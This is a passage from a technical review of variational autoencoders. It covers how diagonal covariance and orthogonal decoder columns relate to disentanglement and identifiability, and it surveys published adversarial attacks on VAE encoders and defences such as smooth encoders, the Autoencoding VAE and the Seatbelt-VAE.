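Here σ² is the variance of the decoder's noise, J is the decoder's Jacobian, d(z) is its output for the code z, and H describes its curvature, or how J changes with the latents. The average is over the codes the encoder might produce for the input x. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are zero when the columns of J are orthogonal.

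A diagonal covariance constrains the decoder only loosely, because the formula requires only the average of the whole bracket to be diagonal. Columns that are not orthogonal at one code can cancel against those at another, and the Jacobian term can cancel against the curvature term. The constraint also applies only near codes that the encoder produces. Allen suggests that these gaps may explain why VAEs disentangle inconsistently from run to run.

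He defines a fully disentangled decoder as one whose output distribution splits into independent parts, each controlled by one latent. He also proves that this happens exactly when the columns are orthogonal and the length of each column depends only on its own latent. Ordinary image factors can easily break the second condition. Moving a large square to the right changes more pixels than moving a small one, so the column for position depends on size. A VAE could recover the square's position and size perfectly and still not meet Allen's definition.

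If the true process and the learned decoder both meet these requirements and produce the same distribution, the factors are identifiable under a further condition that rules out ties. In the linear case, the orthogonal columns of the true process must have different lengths. The diagonal covariance encourages the learned decoder to meet the requirements but does not guarantee that it will.

According to the formula, a larger β widens the encoder's distributions, so the pressure towards orthogonal columns acts over a larger region of codes. A larger β also makes reconstructions blurrier. Allen tried to avoid this on dSprites by reducing β from 1 to 0.001 during training, and reports both sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement.

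### Two conditions under which orthogonality identifies the factors

Simon and colleagues make orthogonality part of the definition of a factor. They assume that different factors change the observation in orthogonal directions at every point, both in the true process and in every model under consideration. Allen reports that Buchholz and colleagues had shown that this assumption is not enough by itself, so the proofs also need technical conditions.

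Under one of these conditions, if the orthogonal directions of one candidate model turn relative to those of another, the turning must be visible when factors change one at a time, not only when several change together. The function that maps factors to observations must also be invertible, very smooth, and well behaved as factors approach the ends of their ranges.

Simon and colleagues then prove two propositions. The first assumes that the factors are independent and that at most one is normally distributed. The second lets the factors depend on each other, but assumes that each has a limited range and that every combination of values is possible. Under either set of assumptions, the factors are identifiable up to a rescaling of each, which may be nonlinear.

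The proposition about independent factors can break the tie between horizontal and vertical position. If the positions are spread evenly over a square, the two diagonals are dependent, so they are not factors. Independence cannot break the tie when two factors are normal and their columns are equally long, which is why the proposition allows only one normal factor.

The proposition about dependent factors covers cases such as altitude and temperature. High places tend to be cold, but a heated mountain hut is both high and warm. If such combinations occur even occasionally, the possible values fill a box. Any alternative set of factors must also fill a box, and the proof shows that the function from one box to the other must map faces to faces and edges to edges. This fixes the directions of the factors along the edges, and the smoothness and turning conditions extend the result to the interior.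 The alternative factors must therefore be the original ones, reordered or rescaled.

Simon and colleagues tested the propositions with 720 normalising flows, which are invertible networks that can calculate the exact probability of each data point. They generated artificial data from 3, 6 or 9 factors, which were either independent or dependent, using two kinds of function with orthogonal columns. For each of the 12 settings, they trained 30 flows with a penalty on non-orthogonal columns and 30 without it.

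All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. The penalty improved recovery substantially and often made it nearly perfect, whether or not the factors were independent. This is strong evidence that a good fit is not enough to recover the factors and that adding orthogonality can be. It is weaker evidence about photographs, because the researchers built the data to satisfy the assumptions. For instance, they mixed evenly spread points into the data with dependent factors to guarantee that every combination of factors occurred.

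Recovery was worse with nine factors. Some flows folded the space of codes onto itself, which violates the assumptions, so the researchers added another penalty to discourage this. That penalty requires some knowledge of the range of the data, although they report that the method can succeed without it. The orthogonality penalty requires the full Jacobian at each training step, which takes too much computation for images.

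### Why this does not contradict the impossibility theorem

Simon and colleagues present their result as a direct challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. Their mathematics is compatible with Locatello and colleagues' theorem, however, because that theorem places no restriction on the decoder.

Suppose again that the hue and size of the discs are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and that their columns are orthogonal and equally long. A decoder for the mixed factors from the theorem's proof produces the same images. But the conversions to and from a normal scale that create those factors stretch hue and size by different amounts at almost every point, so this decoder's columns are not orthogonal. Simon and colleagues' assumption therefore excludes this decoder, which the theorem allows.

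If the program that drew the discs had used the mixed factors, a method based on this assumption would wrongly return hue and size. The assumption is therefore an inductive bias of the kind that Locatello and colleagues said a method must have. Simon and colleagues show that this bias is enough, given their other conditions, without labels or independent factors.

They defend it as a definition, under which a property counts as a factor only if it changes the observation in its own way. The mixed factors would then not qualify, even if a program had used them. This definition is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the properties that people name meet it.

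### Removing the diagonal covariance

If the diagonal covariance aligns the latents, a VAE should disentangle less well without it. Simon and colleagues tested this by replacing the diagonal normal distribution in a β-VAE with one produced by a normalising flow, which can represent correlated and irregularly shaped distributions. They kept the rest of the network and the training procedure the same, and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

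| Dataset | Score | Diagonal encoder | Flexible encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DCI disentanglement | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| dSprites | MIG | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
| 3DShapes | DCI disentanglement | 0.53 ± 0.30 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |
| 3DShapes | MIG | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |

Three other scores also fell on both datasets. If the ± figures are standard deviations across seeds, the drops in the DCI score are about three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the scores varied very widely for the diagonal encoder on 3DShapes, where some runs must have scored far below the average of 0.53. The smallest relative drop was in the FactorVAE metric on dSprites, from 0.65 to 0.60, with a spread of about 0.10 for both encoders.

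Besides changing the correlations between latents, the flexible encoder allows distributions that aren't normal and adds a network to train. It may also store a different amount of information in the code at the same β, which alone could lower the scores. Comparing the two encoders at equal reconstruction error would help separate these explanations.

Rolínek and colleagues ran a cleaner test by giving the encoder a full covariance while keeping its distribution normal. On dSprites, their disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder, which has no noise or prior. The decoder's columns also became almost as far from orthogonal as those of a random decoder. Allen compared diagonal and full covariances on the same images, with five runs per setting. MIG and column orthogonality both broadly increased with β when the covariance was diagonal, but neither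 showed a clear trend when it was full.

Together these tests are good evidence that the diagonal covariance causes much of the alignment in VAEs. They also undermine the idea that pressure towards independent latents is enough, since the more flexible encoders were trained with the same normal prior. According to Allen, further evidence comes from Kumar and Poole, who improved disentanglement by directly encouraging orthogonal columns. But the diagonal covariance is far from sufficient, since the β-VAE that had it still averaged only 0.19 on dSprites.

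### Whether real factors act orthogonally

Whether two factors are orthogonal depends partly on how we describe them. When a square grows around a fixed centre, all four edges move outwards. When it moves right, its right edge covers new pixels and its left edge uncovers old ones, so the two edges' contributions cancel and the columns for size and position are orthogonal. But if position means the location of the left edge, growth moves only the right edge sideways, and the columns are no longer orthogonal. Both descriptions are natural, but a diagonal encoder favours the one based on the centre.

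Some pairs of familiar factors have overlapping effects on an image, however the factors are described. Turning up the lights in a room brightens an object and the wall behind it, while painting the object a paler colour brightens only the object. Both changes brighten the object's pixels, so their columns point partly in the same direction. The preference for orthogonal columns therefore favours some mixture of lighting and object colour over the two factors a person would name.

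The requirement that all combinations occur is also demanding. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets may lack combinations that are physically possible, such as high temperatures at high altitude. They describe the requirement as a property of the world that produces the data, not a guarantee about any finite dataset. A dataset with correlated factors can still meet it if it contains enough exceptions, but no amount of data from people who all wear glasses to read will separate reading from wearing glasses.

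The definition of orthogonality also depends on the reconstruction term, which in most of these analyses compares images pixel by pixel. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) argues that VAEs disentangle because the distances between images under the reconstruction loss happen to correlate with the factors researchers chose, not because of algorithmic choices or the divergence term. The tests with full covariances contradict the strong version of this claim, since they changed the encoder while keeping the images and factors the same. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which a diagonal covariance makes the VAE prefer orthogonal directions, but the images and the reconstruction loss determine which directions those are. Allen cites a 2021 study by Zietlow and colleagues, which found that changes to the data can affect disentanglement,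 as this account predicts.

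## The case that VAE encoders react to meaningless changes

Most evidence that latents match factors comes from clean images from the same source as the training data. A latent that tracks size on those images might still change sharply when someone alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. This is over-sensitivity, a large change in the code when the input changes but its meaning does not. It makes the code less reliable, and it also means the latent may represent something that correlates with size in the test images rather than size itself.

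### Attacks that aim at the code

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, searched for distortions that would make a VAE reconstruct the wrong image. They tried comparing the decoder's output with a target image, but this only blurred the reconstruction. They then aimed at the code instead. For an original image x, their attack looks for the distortion d that minimises

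Δ(zₐ, zₜ) + C × ‖d‖, with L ≤ x + d ≤ U

Here zₐ is the encoder's output for the distorted image x + d, and zₜ is its output for the target image. Δ measures how far apart these two codes are, and ‖d‖ is the size of the distortion. The constant C sets the penalty on distortion, so raising it keeps the image closer to the original but leaves its code further from the target's. L and U are the lowest and highest pixel values allowed. The network's weights stay fixed.

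In a VAE both codes are distributions, and Tabacof and colleagues used the KL divergence for Δ. Suppose one latent has a mean of 1 for the distorted image and −1 for the target, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. The divergence is 2² / (2 × 0.5²), or 8 nats. With a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is only 2 nats, because more noise makes the same gap harder for the decoder to detect.

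The researchers attacked 25 pairs of images from each of MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with 100 values of C per pair. VAEs were much harder to attack than classifiers. Small distortions of the kind that fool a classifier left the reconstructions almost unchanged, and moving the reconstructions closer to the target took a roughly proportional increase in distortion. With hand-tuned values of C, however, they found cases where the distorted image still resembled the original while the reconstruction approached the target.

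They found the same proportionality inside classifiers. A classifier's last step converts internal scores into probabilities, and as the difference between two scores rises steadily from −2 to 2, the probability rises from 12 to 88 per cent. A moderate change inside the network can therefore produce a wrong label, which is a reason for caution about tests that use a classifier to read a VAE's code.

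Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, had more success. In their scenario, two people save bandwidth by sending each other latent codes instead of images. The sender encodes what looks like a picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder produces a request for money. Most of their reported results are for VAE-GANs, VAEs whose decoder also learns to fool a network that distinguishes real images from generated ones. On SVHN, an attack on the code turned about 85 of 100 reconstructions into convincing zeros, while an attack on the decoder's output did so for about 5 of 100.

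As a control, Kos and colleagues added random noise of the same magnitude to MNIST digits, and the reconstructions did not change significantly. The model tolerates most changes of this size but reacts strongly to a few. However, some of their distortions changed the meaning of the image. In a sample of 12 attacked house numbers, two looked like zeros to a person and two more looked like either the original digit or a zero, so an encoder that gives those images the code for a zero is not over-sensitive.

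Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, compared several models on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, and none of their attacks reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input. They scored resistance on a scale where 100 means the attack made no progress toward its target. Against attacks on the code, a simple VAE averaged 25, while DRAW, a VAE that builds an image in 16 steps and attends to one part at a time, averaged 95. Without its attention mechanism, DRAW still scored 75 against attacks on the code, but only 26 against attacks on the output, about the same as the simple VAE's 27. So a model that resists one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to another.

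These results are weaker evidence of over-sensitivity than the word "attack" suggests, but reaching a chosen target is also difficult. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also describes attacks that try to change the code drastically, without aiming for a particular result. A code can be unreliable in this way even if nobody can move it to a chosen target.

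### The ELBO constrains the encoder only at observed inputs

Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, show that a small, carefully chosen change to the input can make a VAE trained on CelebA reconstruct a perceptibly different face. This could happen because the encoder moves the code a long way, because the decoder's output changes too much after a small movement of the code, or both. Cemgil and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the encoder, and trace its behaviour to the training objective.

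Their argument is easiest to follow when there are only a few possible inputs. Suppose the inputs are four shades of grey, numbered from dark to light, and the dataset contains them 5, 0, 3 and 2 times. VAE training maximises the sum of the ELBO over the data:

total = 5 × ELBO(1) + 0 × ELBO(2) + 3 × ELBO(3) + 2 × ELBO(4)

Suppose also that the encoder is a table with one row per shade, and that each row gives the probabilities of four possible codes. The row for shade 2 affects only ELBO(2), which has a weight of zero in the total, so training never adjusts that row. If its random starting values send shade 2 to code 4, they still do so after a million steps. Meanwhile, training may have sent shades 1, 3 and 4 to codes 1, 3 and 4. Darkening shade 3 slightly, to shade 2, then moves the code in the wrong direction, from 3 to 4, which is the code for the lightest shade.

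Cemgil and colleagues state the general result in terms of the empirical distribution π̂(x), the share of the dataset that each input makes up. The average ELBO equals, apart from a constant,

−KL(π̂(x) q(z|x) ‖ p(x|z) p(z))

The encoder q(z|x) appears only in a product with π̂(x). Wherever π̂(x) is zero, the encoder can output anything without affecting the objective.

The decoder is more constrained. Because the encoder adds noise to its codes, the decoder receives many nearby codes for each training image and has to reconstruct the image from all of them. In the example, noise sometimes moves the codes for shades 1 and 3 to code 2, so the decoder may well learn to turn code 2 into the shade in between, shade 2, even though the encoder turns shade 2 into code 4. Cemgil and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a small discrete VAE with random data. Nearby codes gave similar outputs,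 but nearby inputs could have very different codes. Smooth latent traversals, which many researchers take as a sign of a good representation, are therefore evidence only about the decoder.

Decoders are not always smooth. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) attacks the latent code directly. It searches within a small distance of the code for another that ruins the decoder's output, for instance by turning it black, and reports that VAEs are vulnerable to this attack too.

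### From a table to a neural network

A neural network uses the same weights for every input, so training on one image also changes the codes of images outside the dataset. This is why a VAE can encode new photographs sensibly, which a table with a separate row for each input could not do. Cemgil and colleagues claim that the encoder's behaviour away from the data depends entirely on its starting values, which is true of such a table but too strong for a network.

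Sharing weights does not remove the problem, though. Suppose that every training image has two pixels, which always have the same value, and that the mean of a latent is

μ = w₁ × pixel 1 + w₂ × pixel 2

Only the sum of the weights matters on the training images, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same codes as weights of 10.5 and −9.5. But if pixel 1 rises by 0.1 and pixel 2 falls by 0.1, the latent stays the same with the first pair of weights and rises by 2 with the second, which is two standard deviations of the usual prior. Training doesn't remove this sensitivity. Because the two pixels are equal in every training image, each step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between the weights stays at its starting value. The row for shade 2 stayed at its starting value for the same reason.

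A 64 by 64 pixel image can change in thousands of directions, and photographs vary very little in many of them, so it allows much more of this freedom than two pixels do. However, networks usually start with small weights, so weights as far apart as 10.5 and −9.5 would be unlikely to arise by chance alone.

Training could also actively favour large weights. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are nearly but not exactly equal, and the small differences between them may help the decoder reconstruct the image. If so, an encoder that amplifies those differences can achieve a higher ELBO. The over-sensitivity would then come from these differences in the data, and the ELBO's lack of control elsewhere would only allow it to continue.

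The ELBO can't be the only cause, because networks trained without it are just as fragile. In *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022) trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It was right on 92.82 per cent of clean test images and on none after an attack that changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The accuracy of SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to give altered versions of the same image similar codes, fell from 91.25 to 0.63 per cent. The objectives of these methods also cover only the training images and ordinary alterations of them, such as crops. Cemgil and colleagues have identified a real gap in the ELBO, but much of deep learning has the same gap.

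### Training the encoder on its worst cases

Cemgil and colleagues' remedy, the smooth encoder, adds a training requirement at points near the data. In each training step, the encoder maps an image to a code distribution. The method then searches for the perturbation of the image, within a fixed radius, that moves this distribution the furthest. The search uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the shift fastest and pulls the perturbation back if it has left the radius. It uses no label or target image.

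The encoder then encodes the perturbed image as well, and the training objective penalises the distance between the two code distributions. Cemgil and colleagues measure this with the Wasserstein distance, the cost of moving the probability of one distribution to where the other has it. For normal distributions with uncorrelated latents its square is

W² = Σ (difference in means)² + Σ (difference in standard deviations)²

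where the sums run over the latents. If the perturbation takes a single latent from a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 to a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, W² is 4 + 0.04, or 4.04. The full penalty also includes an entropy term, which favours distributions with more spread.

The method uses the perturbed images only to train the encoder. Adding them to the training data would also teach the decoder to generate them, and the decoder only has to reconstruct the original image. Cemgil and colleagues show that a β-VAE can be described the same way, with exact copies of the original as the extra images. A larger β therefore gives the encoder no new examples of how to treat inputs that are close to the training data but not in it.

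A network can reduce a penalty on distance just by shrinking its codes, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. If it halves every code, every distance halves too, and a classifier that reads the codes can double its weights and make the same predictions. The noise in a VAE makes this harder, because closer codes are harder to tell apart unless the noise also shrinks, which the objective discourages. To prevent it, Nguyen and colleagues penalise the KL divergence between the two code distributions, which does not change when the means and noise shrink together.

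They also prove a bound that holds for any later task:

average loss under attack ≤ average loss on clean inputs + (M / √2) × √K

K is the average KL divergence between the code distribution of an image and that of its worst perturbed version, and M is the largest loss the classifier can have on one example. If M is 3 and K is 0.02, an attack can add at most 0.3 to the loss. This bound explains why training an encoder without labels can protect classifiers trained later. On MNIST, with an attack radius of 0.1, a classifier trained on the encoder's codes reached 98.0 per cent adversarial accuracy, close to the 98.5 per cent of a network trained on attacked images with labels. The model is called a VAE, but its weight on the divergence from the prior was zero in this test, so the result is weak evidence about VAEs that use the ELBO.

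### Seventeen attributes of celebrity faces

Cemgil and colleagues' main test used CelebA. They trained a VAE and a smooth encoder, froze both, and trained a linear classifier on each encoder's means for each of 17 attributes, using only clean images. They then tried to change each classifier's answer with a perturbation of radius 0.1, using 100 steps of projected gradient descent from 10 different starting points. The table shows the percentage accuracy for eight of the attributes.

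| Attribute | VAE, clean | Smooth encoder, clean | VAE, attacked | Smooth encoder, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 97.8 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 86.5 |
| Moustache | 96.1 | 95.7 | 0.0 | 84.4 |
| Straight hair | 79.1 | 78.7 | 0.0 | 77.3 |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6 | 95.7 | 0.0 | 33.0 |
| Fringe | 90.3 | 89.6 | 0.0 | 27.0 |
| Smiling | 82.7 | 85.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Gender | 81.1 | 81.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Lipstick | 79.2 | 80.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

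The plain VAE's adversarial accuracy was 0.0 per cent on all 17 attributes. The smooth encoder's adversarial accuracy ranged from 86.5 per cent on baldness to 0.6 per cent on lipstick, and the encoder lost little accuracy on clean images.

The high figures are less impressive because few celebrities are bald or have a moustache. If 2 faces in 100 were bald, a classifier that answered "not bald" to every image would be right 98 per cent of the time, and no attack could lower this, since it ignores the image. It would score higher than the smooth encoder on both clean and attacked images without representing anything. The figures for straight hair also suggest a classifier that rarely changes its answer, because the attack lowered its score by only 1.4 points.

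Smiling and gender divide the faces much more evenly, so a classifier needs information about the face to predict them well. On these attributes, the attack reduced accuracy to about 1 per cent. A classifier that ignored the image and always gave the same answer would be right on roughly half the faces, with or without the attack.

Even so, the smooth encoder probably does reduce over-sensitivity. When the plain VAE scored 0.0 on baldness, the attacker had made the classifier call people with full heads of hair bald. If an attribute is rare, the classifier's boundary should lie far from most faces' codes, so the attacker has to move a code further to cross it. An encoder that limits this movement without stopping it would do well on rare attributes and badly on evenly divided ones, which is roughly what the table shows. Rarity doesn't explain every score, however. Most celebrities don't wear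 glasses in their portraits either, but the smooth encoder scored only 33.0 per cent on eyeglasses.

The perturbations also offer weak evidence. In one example, an attack on the plain VAE's moustache classifier had no visible structure, while the attack on the smooth encoder visibly drew a beard. An encoder that reacts to something that looks like a beard is reacting at least partly to meaning. Cemgil and colleagues selected a few such examples as illustrations, so the examples do not show how often this happens.

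### Re-encoding the decoder's own images

Searching for the worst perturbation at every step makes training slow. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) proposed a faster method. They had noticed that a plain VAE often fails to encode its own output consistently. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded an image of a coloured digit, it gradually changed into a different image. This is the mismatch from the grey-shade example, where the decoder turned code 2 into shade 2 but the encoder turned shade 2 into code 4.

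The Autoencoding VAE (AVAE) encodes a training image, samples a code z, and decodes it into a new image. It then encodes that new image into a second code z′ and trains the encoder to make z′ match z. The objective is the ELBO plus two terms:

E[log p(z′|z)] − E[log q(z′|x̃)]

Here x̃ is the decoder's image. The first term rewards agreement between the codes, and the second rewards the encoder for keeping some noise in z′. For each latent, p(z′|z) is a normal distribution with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ², where ρ is close to 1. The main experiments used ρ = 0.975, so a latent with a value of 1 should be about 0.975 after re-encoding, with a standard deviation of 0.22. If it is 0 instead, the first term is about 9.6 nats lower. These extra terms adjust only the encoder, so the decoder cannot learn to increase them by producing images that are easier to encode.

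The researchers tested the method on ColorMNIST, a set of MNIST digits in seven colours. The table gives a linear classifier's accuracy, in per cent, at recognising the digit when an attacker may alter the image. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the radius is the most the attacker may change each one.

| Encoder | Clean | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 93.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 1 |
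| Smooth encoder, trained at radius 0.1 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at radius 0.2 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 87.3 | 4 |
| AVAE | 97.3 | 88.1 | 54.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain VAE, then trained on its own images | 94.1 | 72.8 | 20.8 | 1.5 |

The smooth encoder's protection ended abruptly beyond the radius used in its training. The AVAE was trained without attacks, so it had no such limit, and its accuracy declined more gradually. The last row is for a version that keeps a trained VAE's decoder fixed and improves the encoder using only images that the decoder generates. Its result shows that a plain VAE's decoder can support a much more robust encoder than normal training produces.

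It is less clear why re-encoding should protect against attacks. An attacker's perturbation usually looks like nothing the decoder would produce. In the two-pixel example, if the decoder always gave both pixels the same value, re-encoding would put no new constraint on the difference between the encoder's weights. Re-encoding may help because VAE reconstructions are blurry. If a sharp photograph and its blurred reconstruction must have the same code, the code can't depend on the fine detail that blurring removes, so attackers can't exploit that detail. Cemgil and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of robustness.

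On CelebA, the AVAE had the same strengths and weaknesses as the smooth encoder. Its adversarial accuracy was 83.9 per cent on baldness, 71.7 per cent on eyeglasses, 5.4 per cent on gender and 3.0 per cent on smiling. Under the same attack, it scored higher on 16 of the 17 attributes than a smooth encoder trained with five-step searches. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 10.7 per cent on gender and 6.3 per cent on smiling, both still very low.

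The paper also compares the AVAE with the stronger smooth encoder from the earlier study, but the comparison gives the AVAE an advantage. The earlier figures come from attacks with 100 steps, whereas the new CelebA attacks had only 20, and weaker attacks produce higher adversarial accuracy. The plain VAE, for example, scored 0.0 per cent on every attribute in the old tests and between 0.0 and 2.3 per cent in the new ones.

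The AVAE also seems to have lost some information in becoming more robust. Its accuracy on clean images was 78.5 per cent for smiling and 82.6 per cent for gender, compared with 87.7 and 87.6 per cent for the plain VAE. Its reconstruction error on CelebA was about 1 per cent higher.

### Whether an over-sensitive latent has meaning

A latent that represents smiling should change when the smile changes and stay the same when it doesn't. If an invisible perturbation moves the latent, one can argue that it never represented smiling and only tracked some pattern of pixels that accompanies smiles in CelebA. The two-pixel example supports this argument. Its weights of 10.5 and −9.5 produce half the sum of the two pixels plus ten times their difference. The difference is always zero on the training images, so the latent equals the image's brightness there, even though the formula gives the difference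 twenty times as much weight as the sum.

ColorMNIST provides the clearest case in these experiments. A linear classifier could read the digit's colour from the plain VAE's code with 100 per cent accuracy on clean images, but with only 19.9 per cent after an attack of radius 0.1. Each of the seven colours has its red, green and blue channels either fully on or fully off, so any two colours differ by the full range in at least one channel. A change of 0.1 covers only a tenth of that range, which is too little to make a person mistake red for yellow.

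The code may still be meaningful despite this. A compass tracks north even though a nearby magnet will turn its needle, and people who keep magnets away can rely on it. Similarly, a latent that equals brightness on every image from the training source would get a perfect MIG and work for any task that uses such images. Whether it really represents brightness depends on whether a representation must also hold for inputs that only an attacker would produce.

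If fragility proved that a model's representations were meaningless, it would prove the same of classifiers. The CIFAR-10 classifier whose accuracy fell from 92.82 per cent to zero had learned from labels that people supplied, and it recognised new photographs of dogs and ships very well. It would be strange to conclude that its internal scores had nothing to do with dogs and ships.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that this fragility arises because images contain faint patterns that people do not perceive but that do predict the class. Classifiers use these patterns, they argued, because training rewards only accuracy. To test this, they altered each training image slightly until a classifier mistook it for another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, nearly all the new labels looked wrong. A new classifier trained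 on this dataset nevertheless did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the small alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

If VAE encoders use patterns of this kind, an over-sensitive latent can be informative about a factor without responding to what a person means by it. That would be a problem for someone who hopes to name each latent and trust the name, but less so for someone who only wants to predict the factor on similar data. Cemgil and colleagues give a different explanation, that the encoder's reactions away from the data reflect a lack of training and may carry no information. Repeating the relabelling experiment with perturbations that move a VAE's code would help separate the two explanations. If a new classifier could learn from those perturbations, they would contain more than the effects of the encoder's starting weights.

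The attribute tests also measure changes in individual latents only indirectly. The AVAE experiments used 64 latents, and a linear classifier adds up contributions from all of them. If each latent has a weight of 1 or −1 and an attacker shifts each by 0.05 in the most harmful direction, the classifier's score moves by 3.2. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply even if every latent changes only slightly, and the fall does not show whether a latent that matches one factor is more stable than one that mixes several.

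Resisting attacks does not show that an encoder's codes are meaningful either, since an encoder that gives every image the same code resists every attack and represents nothing. Nguyen and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem. Suppose two images from different classes are 1.5 times the attack radius apart. The image halfway between them is within the radius of both, so a penalty on code changes pulls both of their codes towards the halfway image's code, which makes the classes harder to separate. *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, by Sun, Chen and colleagues, studies the opposite of over-sensitivity, using large changes to the input to which the model does not respond. Adversarial accuracy cannot detect that failure, because it only tests whether an answer stays the same when it should.

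## Whether disentangling penalties make VAEs harder to attack

The smooth encoder resists attacks because its training includes a search for harmful perturbations. VAEs trained with penalties meant to separate factors are also harder to attack, even though these penalties involve no such search. The researchers who found this effect do not think that disentanglement causes it, although it seems to support the hope that disentangled codes are robust.

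### Attacks on β-TCVAEs

In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019), Willetts, Camuto and colleagues trained β-TCVAEs, which penalise total correlation, on dSprites, pictures of chairs and computer-generated 3D faces. They varied β, the weight of that penalty, and attacked each model much as Tabacof and colleagues had, by searching for a distortion that moves an image's code distribution close to a target image's. They repeated each attack with 50 different penalties on the size of the distortion.

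They measured robustness mainly by the attack loss, which is the divergence that remains between the attacked and target codes at the end of the search, plus the penalty on the distortion. A higher loss means a less successful attack. On all three datasets, models with β above 1 had a much higher attack loss than a plain VAE. Changing the number of latents from 4 to 128 made little difference.

In many cases the loss fell again when β became too large. Willetts and colleagues link this to the weaker pressure to reconstruct images well. In complete posterior collapse, for example, all images have the same code distribution, so the attack loss would be zero, the score of a perfect attack, even if the attacker had not distorted the image.

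A stronger penalty also makes ordinary reconstructions worse, though less so in a β-TCVAE than in a β-VAE. Poor reconstruction could make a model look robust, since an attacker cannot make it output a target it cannot reconstruct. Willetts and colleagues therefore compared how far attacks fell short of the target with each model's error when reconstructing the target directly. For attacks on the code, the shortfall grew faster with β than the reconstruction error did, so poor reconstruction does not explain the whole effect. The difference was much less clear for attacks on the decoder's output.

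### Several layers of latents

Willetts and colleagues then tried to resist attacks without losing so much image quality by using hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of latents, each with a distribution that depends on the layer above. In the simplest version, the decoder takes only the bottom layer as input. Penalising total correlation in that version did not give the protection seen in single-layer models, perhaps because an attacker needs to control only the bottom layer.

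Their solution, the Seatbelt-VAE, has a decoder that reads every layer. It applies the extra penalty only to the top one:

objective = ELBO − (β − 1) × TC(top layer)

The Seatbelt-VAE extends the β-TCVAE from one layer of latent variables to several, so an attacker has to match the target's code in every layer. It resisted attacks on the code and on the output better than the β-TCVAE, and its reconstructions deteriorated more slowly as β rose.

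At the highest β, the attack loss on chairs and faces was about ten million times its starting value. This exaggerates the gain, because the loss has no common scale across models. A gap of 1 between two means contributes 0.5 nats if the encoder's standard deviation is 1, but 5,000 nats if it is 0.01. The negative log-probability that the decoder gives the target image after the attack is more comparable across models, and it only doubled.

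Success is also hard to measure because an attack can miss its target and still damage the reconstruction. In one example from CelebA, the attacker tried to make each model reconstruct a portrait of Hugh Jackman as Anna Wintour. The plain VAE's output looked substantially like Wintour, and the Seatbelt-VAE's still looked like Jackman. The β-TCVAE's output didn't look like Wintour, but it was also a poor picture of Jackman.

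### Protection for classifiers

Willetts and colleagues also trained classifiers on the VAEs' latent codes and attacked the VAEs. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with clean accuracy calculated from the attacked accuracy and the reported drop. Both datasets have ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10 per cent.

| Model | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
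|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 72 | 15 | 57 | 16 |
| β-TCVAE | 69 | 46 | 49 | 26 |
| Seatbelt-VAE | 78 | 57 | 48 | 39 |

The penalised models kept much more of their accuracy under attack than the plain VAE, although both had lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The models ranked in the same order under attack when classifiers used the reconstructed images instead of the codes.

These attacks were weaker than those in Cemgil and colleagues' tests. The attacker chose a target image with a different label and moved the code towards that image's code, without using the classifier. An attacker who tried directly to change the classifier's answer would probably have lowered all these figures. The test also fixed the penalty on distortion instead of capping the distortion's size, which may favour noisy encoders. When the encoder adds more noise, moving the code a given distance reduces the divergence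 by less, so the attacker gains less from each increase in distortion and may stop sooner.

### Why disentanglement may not be the cause

Willetts and colleagues write that the gains are "not generally due to any noticeable improvements in disentanglement itself". In an appendix, they plotted MIG against attack loss for β-TCVAEs trained on faces and chairs, with six values of β from 1 to 10 and either 8 or 32 latents. Models with a higher MIG did not consistently have a higher attack loss. The comparison was small and attack loss is an imperfect measure, so they could have missed a modest effect of disentanglement.

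Their alternative explanation is that the penalties smooth the encoder and decoder. Extra noise makes the code distributions of different images overlap, so the VAE behaves less like a lookup table and has fewer sudden jumps for an attacker to exploit.

A penalty on total correlation can increase this overlap because gaps in the code often make latents dependent. Suppose the codes for a dataset form a ring around an empty centre. If the first latent is zero, the code must be near the top or bottom of the ring, so the first latent gives information about the second. Spreading the codes into the centre reduces this dependence and also removes a region where the decoder was not trained. On CelebA with β = 10, the noise in a β-VAE's code levelled off, while the noise in the β-TCVAE's code reached higher values.

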